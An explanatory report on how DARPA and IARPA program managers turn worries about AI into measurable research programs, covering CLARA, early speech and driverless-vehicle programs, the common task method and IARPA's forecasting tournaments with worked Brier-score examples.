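# How national security research agencies have shaped research on AI reliability and safety

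## How does a program manager turn a worry into a research program?

The US government's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) pay outside researchers to solve technical problems, DARPA for the military and IARPA for the intelligence agencies. Their programs on artificial intelligence (AI) and human judgment have covered speech recognition, forecasting, explanations of AI decisions, hidden tampering in models and, by 2026, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time).

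At both agencies, a single official, the program manager, picks a problem, writes down how to measure progress on it, pays teams from universities and companies to work on it, and stops paying those that fall short. That official's choices strongly influence which worries about AI receive money, and in what form.

### The two agencies

President Eisenhower founded DARPA, originally called ARPA, in early 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik made the United States appear to be falling behind in military technology. DARPA describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 is $4.322 billion, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. Its staff is small for that budget. In 2016 DARPA reported about 220 government employees, nearly 100 of them program managers, overseeing about 250 programs. They work in six technical offices.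 One of these, long called the Information Innovation Office, has run much of the AI research. In May 2026 DARPA (2026) restored its older name, the Information Processing Techniques Office.

IARPA was deliberately modelled on DARPA. IARPA's *Our Mission* says the agency began in 2007, in the reorganisation of intelligence that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the intelligence agencies wanted the kind of edge DARPA had long given the military. It absorbed research units from the National Security Agency, the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Defense One's *The future of intelligence* (2008), and its first permanent director, Lisa Porter, had been a senior scientist at DARPA. In a briefing, IARPA (2017) listed sixteen customers, including the CIA, the Treasury and the Coast Guard. Most of the research it pays for is unclassified, Defense Daily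 reported, but its budget is secret.

### Reliability, security, assurance and safety

The terms "reliability", "security" and "assurance" recur in these programs, and people use them loosely. A system that picks out enemy vehicles in drone footage is reliable if it does so consistently in the conditions where soldiers use it, including dust and bad light. It is secure if an opponent can't break into it, steal it or tamper with it. Assurance is evidence and argument that the system will behave acceptably in a stated use. A reliable system can still lack assurance if nobody can show that it is reliable.

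AI safety is the widest of the four. It means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from a system that performs consistently and that no opponent has tampered with, but that pursues a goal its operators never intended. Work on the other three can miss this danger, so a defence program can make progress on reliability or security without reducing it.

### The life of a program

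Starting a program depends on finding the right manager. DARPA recruits managers from universities, companies and government for limited terms and prints the end date on their badges. *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016), drawn largely from the words of the agency's own staff, puts the usual stay at four or five years and calls the constant turnover DARPA's most distinctive feature. IARPA managers sign contracts of three to five years and win the job partly by pitching a program, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*. IARPA's rule is to start a program only when it has both a powerful idea and an exceptional person to run it. As DARPA acknowledges in its own account, an office may think a problem important and still have no program on it, because nobody has arrived who wants to spend several years working on it.

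The new manager then has to answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wrote for every proposed program. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* has eight of them. In paraphrase, the manager must explain:

- what the program should achieve, in words free of jargon
- how people do the thing today, and where that falls short
- what is new in the approach, and why it might succeed
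- who would care, and what success would change
- what the risks are
- what it will cost
- how long it will take
- which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it worked

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist from Tufts University who managed DARPA programs from 2011 to 2014, adds the question of why DARPA should be the one to do it. IARPA asks nearly the same questions, though the list in its older *Frequently Asked Questions* has no separate question about risk.

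A program manager turns a worry into a research program mainly by answering the question about tests. If the worry is that commanders cannot trust an AI system, the manager has to restate it as a requirement that a research team can meet or miss, such as an error rate no higher than the best existing system's. This has to happen before the agency commits any money, and any part of the worry that the tests don't cover will probably go unfunded.

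*Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021) gives the fullest first-hand account of what comes next. The manager presents the idea for thirty minutes to the Tech Council, made up of the agency's leadership and the heads of its technical offices, and then takes questions for another thirty. The director and deputy director decide. If they approve, the manager writes the solicitation, a public call that sets out the problem, the measures and what each group of researchers should deliver. It usually divides the work into technical areas for different teams. Around the same time, the manager holds a proposers' day to explain the plan to possible applicants. IARPA holds these events earlier, while researchers can still influence the program's design.

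A panel of government experts helps judge the proposals, but the agency can overrule their advice. DARPA's favourite example is an engineer who promised vehicle armour that would improve survival in bomb attacks fivefold. The experts thought a twofold improvement was about the limit and advised rejection. DARPA funded the work anyway and reports a tenfold improvement. DARPA chose this example itself, so it doesn't show how often overruling the experts succeeds.

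The winning teams, which both agencies call performers, then work in phases. PROVERS, a fairly typical program, concerns mathematical proofs about software. DARPA (2023) planned it for 42 months in three phases, with a red team to imitate attackers and a separate federally funded research centre to do the measuring. The manager visits sites, calls meetings, moves resources and looks for approaches that no longer deserve support.

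IARPA spends an unusually large share of a program's budget, about a quarter, on test and evaluation. For a typical unclassified program in 2016, that was around $2.5 million a year, which implies a total budget of some $10 million a year. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said the agency reviewed contracts every six months to decide whether to continue them, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). Outside evaluators score the work, but according to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, the program manager develops the criteria. Independent testing therefore protects against researchers overstating their own results, but much less against a manager choosing the wrong thing to measure.

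Agencies routinely cut programs and projects. DARPA stopped ALASA, a project to launch small satellites from aircraft, at the end of 2015. Tests had shown that its propellant was dangerously volatile, and commercial launch companies were lowering their costs. Matheny estimated in 2016 that about 20 percent of IARPA's programs, and as many as half of the individual research efforts within them, ended without reaching a solution. A year later he put the rate of successful transfer to agencies at 70 percent and complained that it ought to be 50, because a higher figure meant the problems were too easy. In a briefing that same year, IARPA claimed a rate above 70 percent for *completed* research. That count would exclude efforts cancelled early, and IARPA did not say what qualified as a transfer, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a new program will succeed.

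The last stage is transition, the agencies' word for a prototype passing into use. Neither IARPA nor DARPA puts much into use itself. IARPA hands its results to the intelligence agencies, and DARPA looks for a military service or a company to take over. Matthew Hepburn, a DARPA manager, thought this could take five or ten years. Most managers leave sooner, so the person who knows best what a prototype was for has often gone before anyone decides whether to adopt it. Fisher, for example, ran her $80 million program on hard-to-hack software for only the first half of its four and a half years.

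### CLARA, a program of 2026

DARPA's documents for CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) show these steps on a small scale. The agency published the solicitation on 10 February 2026. DARPA's *CLARA* starts from dissatisfaction with how industry tries to make AI trustworthy.

Machine learning systems, including large language models, learn patterns from data. They apply to almost anything, but it is hard to check why they gave a particular answer. Automated reasoning uses logic to derive each conclusion from explicit rules, so every answer comes with a proof that a person can read. However, it has a narrow range of uses, and the calculations can become too long to complete. Companies usually attach a reasoning tool to the outside of a language model. CLARA aims to put the logic inside, so that the model's learning and answers both depend on it.

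Benjamin Grosof manages the program, and its design reflects his earlier work. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, cites a 2015 pilot of his that encoded a Federal Reserve banking regulation as logical rules. He says it was about a thousand times faster than the mostly manual practice of the day and produced about a hundredth of the false alarms. CLARA explores whether that kind of checkable reasoning can extend to machine learning in general. A manager with a different background might have responded to the same worry with more testing, or with research on the inner workings of neural networks.

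One obstacle is the number of probabilities a system may have to handle. Suppose it has to reason about 600 statements, each true or false, and the probability of every combination. With no further structure, it needs 2^600 numbers, which is more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 clusters of ten that can be treated separately, it needs only 60 × 2^10, or 61,440. A prospective applicant objected that in practice nobody knows the clusters beforehand, and that having to learn them might bring back the original difficulty. DARPA replied that learning them need not do so, and called it one of the program's technical challenges.

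The solicitation turns all this into six measures.

| Measure | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Automatic proofs for the system's answers, with an error rate no worse than the best existing system's | Same |
| Reliability of the combined system | Better than a traditionally built system, including on unusual cases | Same |
| Kinds of technique combined | At least two, one from each branch of AI | At least three, two of them machine learning |
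| Computing time | Polynomial when giving answers | Polynomial when giving answers and when training |
| Training data needed | No target | Less than the best existing system needs |
| Integration of the teams' tools | Mostly pass or fail, on patterns the evaluators choose | Same |

Polynomial time means that the work grows as a fixed power of the input's size. Computers can often handle this growth, while exponential growth soon becomes impractical. To measure reliability, Grosof expects to use the area under the ROC curve or a similar measure. This area is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

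CLARA has two technical areas. Teams in the first develop the new methods, and teams in the second build a software library that lets the methods work together. No organisation may win awards in both. The 24-month program is divided into three-month steps, with workshops throughout and a hackathon in each phase. In the hackathons, teams from the first area tackle a scenario written by the independent evaluators. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reported that payments depend on milestones such as demonstrations and reports. Each award is capped at $2 million across both phases, including up to $60,000 in hackathon prizes. After an amendment by DARPA (2026), proposals were due on 17 April, with a planned start on 22 June. On that timetable, the first phase ends in autumn 2027.

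DARPA expects teams to release their software and algorithms as open source, and it strongly prefers open data. Teams may use language models as components, but DARPA will not supply them, and teams must pay for computing out of their award. Two million dollars over two years is not enough to train anything close to a frontier model, so CLARA teams can at most show that a method works on smaller systems. Others would have to test whether it scales.

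DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) reveals more than the solicitation's summary, because applicants used it to question the program's weak points. One asked whether teams would tune their methods to the evaluators' hackathon scenarios. DARPA answered that the hackathons count for only part of one measure, and that most of the other measures apply to problems the teams themselves propose. This addresses the worry about tuning, but it also lets each team suggest its own problem, its own data and the existing system it has to beat. The evaluators check the results and have a say in the choice of comparison, but a team that is good at finding problems where the existing system is easy to beat still starts with an advantage.

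Another applicant asked about one of Grosof's examples, a rule against striking a target too close to a school bus. Logic handles such a rule well when the facts are certain, but sensors give probabilities, and the applicant wanted to know at what probability the system should hold back. DARPA replied that CLARA focuses on inferences that carry probabilities and information about their quality, such as upper and lower bounds. This is a sensible technical goal, but it doesn't answer the question. Somebody still has to decide how much risk to the children is acceptable, and none of the six measures covers that decision.

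CLARA's vocabulary shows the same narrowing. Grosof defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability, achieved through automated proofs, and treats reliability as one component of it. In the wider sense of assurance, a proof is one piece of evidence among several. It can establish that an answer follows from the rules and the learned model, but it takes another kind of evidence to establish whether the rules are right for the situation or whether the object on camera was a bus.

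### What sets the model apart

In a peer-reviewed grant system such as the National Science Foundation's (NSF), researchers propose their own questions and other scientists rank the proposals. At DARPA, the question is already set when proposals arrive. Fisher found that reading them felt very different from reviewing for the NSF, because her own program's success depended on them. Matheny called gathering experts in a room one of the worst ways to decide on funding, because the loudest or most senior person tends to prevail. He preferred anonymous proposals or a simple average of scores.

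Philanthropic funders can also back a single person's judgment, and do it faster, but they have no military or intelligence customer waiting for the result and seldom pay for a separate team to test it. A company laboratory has the models and computing power that a CLARA team lacks. But it can drop a line of work without telling anyone, whereas DARPA's fundamental research awards carry no restrictions on publication, according to the agency's *Structured for innovation*.

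Outside observers mostly agree on why the model has worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* points to a flat organisation, managers with limited terms and wide freedom to take risks, and special powers over hiring and contracts granted by Congress. Money is a poor explanation, at least for recent decades, because DARPA's funding after inflation was slightly lower in 2021 than in 1996. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* discusses the work of William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta, who argue that DARPA can address long problems with short programs because its programs are "multigenerational", with promising results from one effort leading to another.

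The failure of HSARPA, the Department of Homeland Security's version of DARPA, is the best evidence that rotating managers are not enough without independence. HSARPA recruited many of its first staff from DARPA. According to *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, the department never let it operate as a separate unit and placed it under a conventional budget and policy office, and much of the early staff left in frustration.

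DARPA has also changed a lot over the decades. The Good Science Project, which studies the agency's history, argues that you can't understand an old success without knowing the political oversight and research community of its time. The early internet is therefore weak evidence about what a $2 million AI program can do in 2026. IARPA is changing too. In April 2026 it released five AI-focused programs under a new "accelerator" framework, which it says will bring emerging technology to the intelligence agencies faster and fit it more closely to their immediate needs (IARPA, 2026).

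## How did early DARPA programs decide what counts as progress in AI?

When DARPA began funding AI in the 1960s, it asked for little proof of progress. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remember the agency's grants as "patient money", with no deliverables or statement of work. Researchers gave small demonstrations, and a good one made people say that no machine had done that before. Over the next four decades, DARPA tried stricter tests: a numerical target for speech recognition, a timetable of public demonstrations for a driverless vehicle, a shared yearly test for speech researchers and, finally, a race across a desert.

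### Speech Understanding Research, 1971–76

Some of the pressure for change came from Congress. The Mansfield Amendment, part of the military authorisation act for fiscal year 1970, barred the Defense Department from paying for research that had no direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but managers still had to explain what a project was for. A machine that obeyed spoken commands was easier for them to justify than open-ended research on intelligence.

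In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew up the targets for a five-year program called Speech Understanding Research. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers. It should handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, make semantic errors less than 10 percent of the time, and use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. A semantic error meant misunderstanding the request, so a system could mishear a word and still succeed. The group also made the problem easier by allowing a quiet room, cooperative speakers of General American English and an artificial grammar, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*.

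Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon, met the target. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and a semantic error rate of about 5 percent, and it needed roughly a tenth of the permitted computing. Its designers had combined the vocabulary, pronunciations and grammar into a single network in advance. Each path through the network represented one permitted sentence as a sequence of sounds. As a person talked, Harpy matched the incoming sounds against the network and kept only the few most promising paths. This saved a great deal of computing, but Harpy could not correctly recognize a request phrased in a way its designers had not foreseen.

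According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's later AI effort, the agency withdrew all support from speech recognition in 1976 because the field did not seem to be making adequate progress. Harpy had met the specification, but only with concessions that a pilot or a ship's officer could not have relied on. The program also gave DARPA no good way to compare approaches, because a better score could mean a better method or just an easier task. Carnegie Mellon's systems retrieved documents, while other teams' systems answered questions about travel budgets or naval ships, each with its own grammar.

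Heilmeier, then DARPA's director, had little other evidence to rely on. In 1975 he asked the Jasons, a group of scientists who study national security problems, to assess the agency's AI research. Saul Amarel, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, interviewed the leaders of the field and wrote two pages. Roland and Shiman summarise them as a rather vague assurance that AI was promising and had done interesting things. The pages did not answer Heilmeier's own question about tests.

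### Strategic Computing, 1983–93

DARPA returned to AI in 1983 with much more money, through a program called Strategic Computing. The program spent just over $1 billion in ten years, a figure Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. The plan was to advance computer chips, computer design and AI software together until they produced machine intelligence. Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, wanted to follow the research wherever it proved fruitful. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for products, and that ambitious products would pull the research forward.

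Cooper's view prevailed, at least on paper. The program promised three applications. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, each was meant to attract a different military service: a robotic vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy.

The Autonomous Land Vehicle's tests were the most public. Clint Kelly, the DARPA official in charge, asked computer vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable, found their answers too cautious and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and he and they settled on a schedule that Kelly considered too easy and the researchers still thought too hard. The contractor, Martin Marietta, met the schedule.

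| Demonstration | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | One kilometre of fairly straight paved road, at least 75 percent of it under visual control | 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, 870 of them under visual control |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on a straight road, a sharp curve at 3 km/h, then turn round and return, with no driving blind | Passed, with often erratic behaviour |
| November 1987 | A top speed of 20 km/h and an average of 10 km/h | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered around plastic bins |

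The vehicle was less capable than these results suggest. Shadows, low sun and dirt on the tarmac disrupted its vision system, which could work one day and fail the next. One of its road-following methods assumed that the ground was flat. An obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so its makers couldn't test it in a car park. These shortcuts helped Martin Marietta pass the next demonstration but did little for computer vision in general. DARPA had also promised university researchers that they could test risky ideas on the vehicle, but it was usually in use for rehearsals. It went through more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration.

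Roland and Shiman call this the tyranny of the demonstration. The day after the successful run in November 1987, a review panel of officials and researchers visited the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the program "too much demo-driven". He said they spent much of their effort looking for existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the program the following April, after a first phase that had cost more than $13 million. The Army had never shown much interest. One officer complained that the vehicle was an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white.

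For the Navy's project, developers installed prototypes in a room near the operational headquarters of the Pacific Fleet and fed them the same data that the headquarters received. Naval officers used the prototypes and said what needed fixing. By the late 1980s, two of the five planned components were fully operational. One tracked the readiness of ships, and the other compared American and hostile forces. The Air Force's pilot's associate produced useful components, but DARPA cancelled it before it became the assistant the plan had described.

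Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed as a coordinated drive for machine intelligence because its parts were never integrated. Speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded the 1983 goals, while computer vision and general-purpose expert systems (programs that reason from specialists' rules) fell far short. Roland and Shiman still think DARPA probably spent the money as effectively as any government research program. But they criticize the agency for letting the program disappear without a public accounting, and they want Congress to require one for projects of this size.

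In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, Gwern suggests that many of the goals were premature, and the vehicle's history fits that reading. Engineers can assemble existing technology to meet a deadline, but in 1985 nobody had a vision method that worked in all lighting and on all roads, and adding 20 percent to the schedule could not produce one.

### The common task method

John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, led a damning review of machine translation in 1966 and attacked speech recognition in 1969. In *Emerging trends*, Kenneth Church (2017) blames Pierce's charges of "glamour and deceit" for a funding winter. He credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, with ending it in the mid-1980s by making evaluation central. Church, who has worked in the field since then, believes no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time.

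Church's account is a little too neat. DARPA launched Speech Understanding Research *after* Pierce's attacks, and Roland and Shiman date Wayne's management of the speech program only from 1988, when Strategic Computing was already paying for speech work. The new method of evaluation is easier to establish. Researchers now call it the common task method, and it worked roughly like this:

1. DARPA chose a task with known right answers, such as writing down the words in a recording.
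2. It paid for a shared collection of recordings and correct transcripts. One such collection, Resource Management, served the program for five years, according to Doddington, in *CSR Corpus Development*.
3. The participants agreed on one score and one way of calculating it.
4. Teams trained their systems on part of the collection. The organisers kept other recordings back for a held-out test, on speech that no team had used.
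5. On a set date, every team ran its system on the test recordings and sent in the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards institute, scored them all in the same way.
6. The teams met, compared scores and explained their methods. Barry Boehm, who directed the DARPA office responsible, called these meetings "bake-offs".
7. Once a task became too easy, DARPA replaced it with a harder one. The successor to Resource Management added unlimited vocabulary and spontaneous speech.

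The statistician David Donoho later identified three parts of the method: public training data, competitors working on the same prediction task, and a referee that automatically scores their entries on hidden data. Decades after the early DARPA programs, IARPA's TrojAI program used the same idea, with a public leaderboard for detecting tampered models.

For speech, the agreed score was the word error rate. The scorer lines up the system's output with the correct transcript so that as few corrections as possible are needed, then counts three kinds of mistake. A substitution (S) is a wrong word, a deletion (D) is a missing word and an insertion (I) is an extra one. If the speaker said N words:

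word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "show all ships near the gulf", and the system writes "oh show tall ships near gulf". It has inserted "oh", substituted "tall" for "all" and deleted "the". Three errors in six spoken words give an error rate of 50 percent. Insertions count as errors but do not add to the number of spoken words, so a very bad system can score above 100 percent. In an example from ISIP, a speech research group, a system makes two substitutions, one insertion and one deletion on four spoken words. Its error rate is 100 percent, although it got one word right.

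The formula gives every word the same weight. If a system transcribes "do not fire" as "do fire", its word error rate is only 33 percent, lower than in the example about ships, even though this mistake would matter far more to a navy. The 1971 target had counted errors of meaning, which are closer to what users care about, but word error rate was easier to score because it could be computed automatically and left little room for dispute.

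*More than Marketing?* (2024) describes Church's argument that easy scoring made "hill climbing" possible. Researchers could make a small change, score the system again and keep the change if the error rate fell. They no longer had to wait for an occasional evaluation.

In an abstract for a talk at the 2011 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that DARPA's common tasks began as insurance against fraud but turned out to be an extraordinarily good way for researchers to communicate. Teams working on the same problem could quickly understand one another's results, and newcomers didn't have to collect their own speech recordings before starting.

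By autumn 1989 Sphinx, another system from Carnegie Mellon, was recognising a 1,000-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, in close to real time. Harpy's 1976 result looks similar, but it measured understanding under Harpy's own grammar, on its own task. The two percentages alone therefore cannot show how much the field had improved in thirteen years, which is a fair argument for a common test.

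Parts of this method came from outside DARPA. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives much of the credit to Fred Jelinek's speech group at IBM. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of the principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and says DARPA added the authority and money to make the method normal practice. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) observes that shared tasks and leaderboards have since become common in speech, language, computer vision and machine learning.

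### The Grand Challenges, 2004 and 2005

DARPA put more emphasis on yearly measurement under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* summed up the Tether years as "show me the metrics". During that period the agency funded CALO, the office assistant project that led to Siri, and returned to work on driverless vehicles.

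Congress had given DARPA the power to award prizes, and in 2003 the agency decided to use it to speed up the development of autonomous ground vehicles. Instead of choosing a lead contractor and setting a series of milestones, as it had before, DARPA let anyone who qualified enter a vehicle in a race across the Mojave Desert, with no human driver or remote control allowed. The fastest vehicle to complete the course within the time limit would win.

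On 13 March 2004, fifteen finalists in a DARPA race for driverless vehicles set out from Barstow, California, for Primm, Nevada, competing for a $1 million prize. None finished the route of about 140 miles. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, covered a little over seven miles. DARPA did not award the prize and announced another race with a prize of $2 million.

On 8 October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. According to DARPA, Stanford University's entry won the $2 million prize in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging about 19 miles an hour. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reported that 23 vehicles started and that four of the finishers took less than seven and a half hours, within the ten-hour limit.

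The fifth finisher, a large truck called TerraMax, took more than twelve hours, too long to win. But Oshkosh Defense developed it into an unmanned vehicle for the Marine Corps, and in 2014 DARPA listed it among the military results of its races. Speed alone was a good way to pick a winner, but it didn't reliably show which vehicle a military customer would want.

The race was as much a public spectacle as the demonstrations of the 1980s, but it worked better, partly because DARPA could let entrants fail. Martin Marietta had been the only contractor building the Autonomous Land Vehicle, so a breakdown in front of the press would have embarrassed the whole Strategic Computing program. In 2004 every team failed, and the agency ran the race again with the same basic test. The entrants were free to try different methods, and they paid for much of the work themselves, so the result cost more than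 the prize money.

Better sensors and two more decades of research on computers and machine learning must also have helped, and the race results don't show how much each contributed. The races also tested less than ordinary driving requires, because DARPA gave the vehicles a route to follow and there was no city traffic. DARPA says the events built a community that made fleets of autonomous vehicles a near certainty. The agency is judging its own program, but the increase in the longest distance driven, from seven miles to 132 in nineteen months, is hard to dismiss.

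### Did shared metrics rescue the field or narrow it?

Church claims that only evaluation could have restored the funding, but no record can prove what would have happened without it. The success of speech recognition within Strategic Computing gives his claim some support, as does the contrast with vision, where the promises were grand and the tests were specific to a single vehicle. But Roland and Shiman also credit faster computers and useful ideas from linguistics for the success in speech recognition, and vision may just have been the harder problem. There is better evidence for Liberman's more modest claim that common tasks helped researchers compare methods and let more people join in.

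Critics say that judging AI research by benchmark scores reduced its variety. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks encourage a "scientific monoculture". If researchers can publish well only by beating the best existing score, their safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly. Koch and Peterson partly blame this for the rapid decline of approaches such as support vector machines after deep learning took off around 2014. Deep learning models usually score better with more data and computing power, so they are well suited to research judged by benchmark scores.

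Some of the researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* say DARPA's metrics held back neural networks, the basis of deep learning, until 2011, because ideas that did badly in early evaluations lost their funding. This complaint and the seemingly opposite one can both be true, because a shared test rewards whatever scores best at the moment. That worked against neural networks until they became strong enough to benefit from it.

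Metrics are not the only cause of conformity, though. Strategic Computing, which relied far more on plans and demonstrations than on common tasks, also largely discounted neural networks. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) describes repeated changes of fashion in the field, the first of them well before leaderboards existed. Church still has doubts about how far the latest one went. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), he recalls that the people who revived statistical methods in the 1990s had wanted only "a seat at the table".

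How much harm a metric does probably depends on whether anyone will fund work that scores badly on it. While Martin Marietta was trying to meet its speed targets, Ronald Ohlander, another DARPA program manager, backed a cheaper research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon called Navlab. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second, too slow to pass any of Kelly's demonstrations. Navlab lasted longer than the Autonomous Land Vehicle, and Navlab's successor used neural networks to reach 62 miles an hour on the highway.

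## What did IARPA's forecasting tournaments measure and find?

In 2010 IARPA applied the common task method, which DARPA had used on speech recognition, to human judgment. In its Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE), which ran until 2015, five teams forecast the same political, military and economic events, and IARPA scored them all with one formula. This was an unusually clean held-out test, because nobody could tune a method to answers that didn't exist yet.

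### The problem and the targets

Jason Matheny, later IARPA's director, designed the program. In *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, a briefing for possible applicants, Matheny (2010) reported that analysts at the intelligence agencies made forecasts alone or in small groups, usually expressed them in words, and seldom quantified how much they disagreed. Forecasts in words are hard to score because, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments*, "might happen" can mean anything from a 10 to a 90 percent chance, depending on the context.

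Researchers already knew that a mathematical combination of many independent forecasts usually beats a single expert or a committee. IARPA's solicitation *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010) named two such methods that had proved hard to improve on: the plain average of everybody's probabilities, and the prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 60 cents, the market implies a chance of about 60 percent. IARPA thought a team might beat both by using forecasters' track records, ways of thinking and other data to learn who deserved more weight. Nobody had yet tried this with detailed data on large numbers of people.

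IARPA defined success as a percentage improvement over the plain average of a separate group's forecasts. The government's test and evaluation team would recruit that group. The target was 20 percent in the first year, 35 in the second, 50 in the third and "50+" in the fourth. Six weeks earlier, Matheny had proposed a five-year program with a fourth-year target of 65 percent. Teams that offered only minor improvements would lose their funding.

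IARPA designed some of the rules around how the agencies might use the winning method. A forecast could take no more than a few minutes, all training had to happen inside the software, and nobody could earn money for being accurate. IARPA also planned to test whether ordinary users understood the results, and by the third year those users had to average 95 percent on a quiz. For the fourth year, it planned a trial with intelligence analysts.

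Each team nominated 50 questions a year, along with the references that would settle them. The program manager then assigned about 100 questions a year, the same ones to every team. One example, given in an essay from the U.S. Naval Institute, was whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by 30 September 2011. The question names a person, an office and a date, so people who disagree about Zimbabwean politics can still agree on the answer. A U.S. president might care more about whether Mugabe was losing his grip on power, but nobody could score forecasts about that.

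IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists five lead contractors: Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the Berkeley team, which worked with the University of Pennsylvania and called itself the Good Judgment Project.

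### The Brier score

For events that either happen or don't, IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, a formula from weather forecasting. For each possible outcome, the scorer takes the probability that the forecaster gave it, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the sum over all outcomes:

Brier score = Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 2. Some papers score only the probability that the event happens and leave out the probability that it doesn't. This halves the score on a yes-or-no question but doesn't affect percentage differences between scores.

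Suppose Ana gives a 90 percent chance that a president will leave office by June, and Ben gives 60 percent. If the president leaves, Ana scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02, and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32. If the president stays, Ana scores 1.62 and Ben scores 0.72. Now suppose Ana answers 90 percent and Ben answers 60 percent on each of ten such questions, and seven of the events happen.

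| Forecast each time | Score when the event happens | Score when it doesn't | Average over the ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Ana) | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 60% (Ben) | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ana's overconfidence worsens her score so much that she would have done equally well by answering 50 percent every time. Someone who says 70 percent, which is how often the events happen, would get the best score. Statisticians call this kind of scoring rule proper, because forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe.

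Forecasters in ACE could change their answers until a question closed, and the score averaged their accuracy over all the days it was open. Someone who predicted an event two months ahead therefore scored better than someone who predicted it only the day before.

The Brier score combines two skills. Calibration means that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Resolution means giving clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says 20 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Mathematically:

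Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Variability depends on how often the events happen, and forecasters can't change it. This is one reason Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared fairly.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

A government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, reports that four of the five teams, all but Good Judgment, had trouble finding and keeping enough forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that Good Judgment began its first year with 2,246 people, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate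 training. Those who answered enough questions received $150 for the year, regardless of accuracy.

The project also ran experiments within the competition. It randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, to discuss questions in online teams, or to trade in a prediction market. It also randomly assigned who received training. The more effective of the two courses took about 45 minutes and taught people about probability. It also taught them to start with how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and the habit of seeking only evidence that supports what they already think.

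After the first year, the researchers took the top 2 percent, 60 people in all, and put them into five elite teams of twelve. They called them superforecasters. These are the average Brier scores from the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
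| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

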